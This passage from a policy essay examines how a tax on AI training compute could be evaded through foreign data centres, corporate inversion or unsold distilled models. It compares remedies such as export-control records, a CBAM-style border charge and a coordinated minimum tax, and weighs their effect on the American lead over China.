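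The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 37 years on that many chips. The rule also covers remote access used to train models for these companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Without a similar provision, a developer could avoid a compute tax by paying an independent company to do its training.

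The rule could also provide records for a tax. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if monthly reports list the chips and who will use them. A tax office could compare these reports with what American developers declare in those countries. The tax office would need similar reports for Canada and Finland.

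The legal basis for regulating rented compute is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill to give the agency authority over remote access. A tax passed by Congress would not depend on BIS's authority, but enforcing it might require export-control records.

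On 20 November, the day after the rule was published, Trump threatened his "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He gave no rate or starting date and said he had not yet told his own officials. He said his administration would not allow Google's investment in Finland. Information Age notes that he didn't say whether the tax would apply to data centres that American companies lease rather than build.

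The president can't create such a tax alone. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and IBTimes UK points out that Trump named no law that delegates this power to him. Tariffs apply to imported goods, so they don't cover a building in Finland. In 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the emergency-powers law he had used for tariffs does not authorise them.

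If Congress passed a tax on foreign data centres, the tax could stop developers from escaping a domestic compute tax by training abroad. The two rates would have to be equal, or developers would still save money by moving to wherever the rate was lower. A tax only on foreign sites would move training to the United States instead of slowing it, except where developers could not find enough power and land there.

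An American developer could try to escape an ownership tax by becoming a foreign company. US tax law treats a company as American if it moves its legal home abroad but the same shareholders still own at least 80 percent of it. Founders could instead start a new company abroad, or license their methods to a Canadian partner that trains a model and sells access back to them. The law could tax whoever controls or pays for the training, not only the legal owner. Researchers could still leave for a foreign developer, which might pay them more out of the tax it saved, and the law could not easily stop them.

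Auditors would also need evidence from abroad. They could demand an American company's records at home but could not enter a Finnish data centre without Finland's permission. If records were missing, the law could treat the developer as having used every chip there for training all year.

### Charging foreign-trained models at the border

A government could tax a foreign-trained model when its developer starts selling it in the country. The closest precedent is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers of steel, cement and some other goods must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide the manufacturer emitted making them. The certificate costs about as much as a permit in the EU's own carbon market, so a foreign steelmaker gains little from being outside that market.

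The charge took full effect in January 2026, but no importer has paid it yet. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September that year to hand over those for 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. The certificate price was €75.36 a tonne in the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 in the second and €82.32 in the third, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026).

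The first bills will also be small, because European factories still get most of their permits free and importers receive a matching discount. Suppose a company imports steel whose production caused 2,000 tonnes of emissions. At the third-quarter price, the full charge would be about €165,000. If the steel is as clean as the EU's benchmark, the discount for 2026 is 97.5 percent and the importer owes about €4,100. The discount shrinks to zero by 2034. The first year therefore can't show whether the charge prevents leakage.

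Under the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM), importers without verified emissions figures have to use default values, which S&P Global's *Inside CBAM's first year* (2026) describes as "punishing". It also says the charge is speeding up carbon pricing in countries from India to Brazil. A government whose exporters will have to pay the EU anyway may prefer to collect the money itself. A border charge on AI models could encourage other countries to adopt a compute tax for the same reason, if the market behind it were large enough.

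Under the EU's carbon border charge, importers can deduct a carbon price paid abroad, minus any refund or compensation, and an independent certifier has to check the payment, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. A border charge on AI models would need the same rule. A company that has subtracted Alberta's 2 percent hardware levy from its provincial income tax should get no credit for the levy.

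Charging for a model trained abroad is harder than charging for imported steel because a developer trains a model once and can sell it everywhere. Suppose a developer trains a model abroad, would have owed $350 million at the American rate, and makes 40 percent of the model's sales in the United States. If the United States charges in proportion to sales, it collects $140 million and the developer avoids the other $210 million. If it charges the full $350 million and other countries do the same, the developer pays several times for one training run. Charging in proportion to sales works well only if most large markets take part.

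A border charge would miss models that developers never sell. A company could use its strongest model only for its own research, or give it away for anyone to download. It could also sell a smaller model distilled from the large one. Importers can avoid the EU's border charge on steel in a similar way, by bringing in finished products made from it. The European Commission has proposed extending the charge in 2028 to 180 such products, including washing machines. To cover distilled models, an AI charge would have to count the calculations used to make both the larger model and the one on sale.

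Other countries might also retaliate, as the United States has threatened to do over taxes on digital services. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that keep these taxes, which at least 18 countries have, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants digital taxes on U.S. services axed worldwide*. A country that put a charge on American-trained models could lose access to the chips its own data centres need.

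### A foreign rival

None of these designs would make a Chinese developer pay for a model that it trains on Chinese chips and sells in China. An American tax would therefore use up some of the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American researchers discovered, so Chinese developers would have less to copy if American ones slowed down.

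Suppose the lead is six months and half of China's progress depends on American progress. If American developers stopped, China would continue at half speed and catch up in a year, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimates. The 100 percent tax would set American developers back by five months and Chinese developers by two and a half, so the lead would shrink to three and a half months. If China's progress did not depend on American progress at all, the lead would shrink to one month. If the lead were only four months, American developers would end up a month and a half ahead if half of China's progress depended on theirs, and a month behind if none of it did.

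A tax that kept rising would eventually erase any American lead. If the tax slowed American progress by a fifth, a six-month lead would last five years with the assumed amount of copying and two and a half years without it. The AI Futures Project thinks a one-sided slowdown can gain at most a year or so.

It also argues that racing may not preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from a hostile state's hackers. China could steal a very capable model soon after an American company trained it. If developers used a slower period to improve their security, they might have a larger lead when models become most dangerous. A risk levy would give them a specific reason to do that, unlike a plain compute tax.

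Opponents can answer that both estimates are judgments by a group that wants AI to slow down. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on American work, and they could become less dependent as they get more chips. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The November rule on rented chips, by contrast, restricts Chinese developers' access. Faivre and Cen also warn that a tax could weaken American companies against foreign competitors, even if the companies stayed in the United States, by leaving them less money for research.

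The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. That is more realistic under a pause than under a tax. During a pause, developers keep their chips and use them to serve customers, so they can return to research within days. Under a tax, they would build fewer data centres, and if it were repealed they would need about two years to build the missing ones. A refund for compute that serves customers would reduce this problem, since developers would still have a reason to build data centres.

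### A coordinated minimum tax

Governments could agree on a minimum compute tax and collect any shortfall from their own companies. Suppose the minimum is 20 percent and an American developer buys $2 billion of compute in a country that charges 5 percent. The developer pays $100 million there and $300 million to the United States, the same $400 million total it would have paid at home. The other country could raise its own rate to 20 percent and collect the extra $300 million itself without driving the developer away.

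The global minimum tax on corporate profits, which more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021, works in much the same way. If a large multinational pays less than 15 percent on its profits in a country, other governments can collect the difference. Negotiators expected the wider agreement to raise up to $192 billion a year, according to Euro2day's Greek report *Ο Τραμπ απειλεί με παγκόσμιο φορολογικό πόλεμο* (January 2025).

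That month, Trump withdrew American support and ordered officials to prepare retaliation against countries that applied such taxes to US companies. A year later, the other countries agreed to exempt multinationals with American parents from the top-up taxes that foreign governments collect on profits earned outside their borders. A country can still apply its own 15 percent minimum to profits earned within its borders. A minimum compute tax with the same exemption would be almost useless, since most frontier developers are American.

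The profit tax also has an exemption that would favour moving data centres. A multinational can exclude profits equal to a percentage of its payroll and physical assets in each country. For assets, the share started at 8 percent and falls to 5 percent by 2033. At 5 percent, a data centre with $10 billion of buildings and chips would shield $500 million of profit a year from the minimum tax. Governments designed the exemption to spare real factories and target companies that only book profits in tax havens. A compute tax is aimed at real data centres, so it should have no such exemption.

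A minimum compute tax could start with fewer countries than the profit tax. The United States has most of the leading developers and chip designers, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. The two governments could require data centres abroad to pay the minimum tax as a condition of buying advanced chips. This would cover most of the countries that host American developers, though it would also give those countries a reason to buy Chinese chips.

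Adding China would be harder, because a government can tax a developer and quietly return the money as a subsidy. The EU's certifiers check whether carbon prices have been refunded, but an American auditor would struggle to trace every payment between a Chinese company and the state. Each side could more easily check how many chips the other's developers were running. A shared limit on training compute may therefore suit an agreement with China better than a shared tax.

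A tax could still make such an agreement safer. The AI Futures Project warns that chips could pile up during a long international slowdown and allow a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. If a tax had led both countries to buy fewer chips, neither could speed up so quickly.
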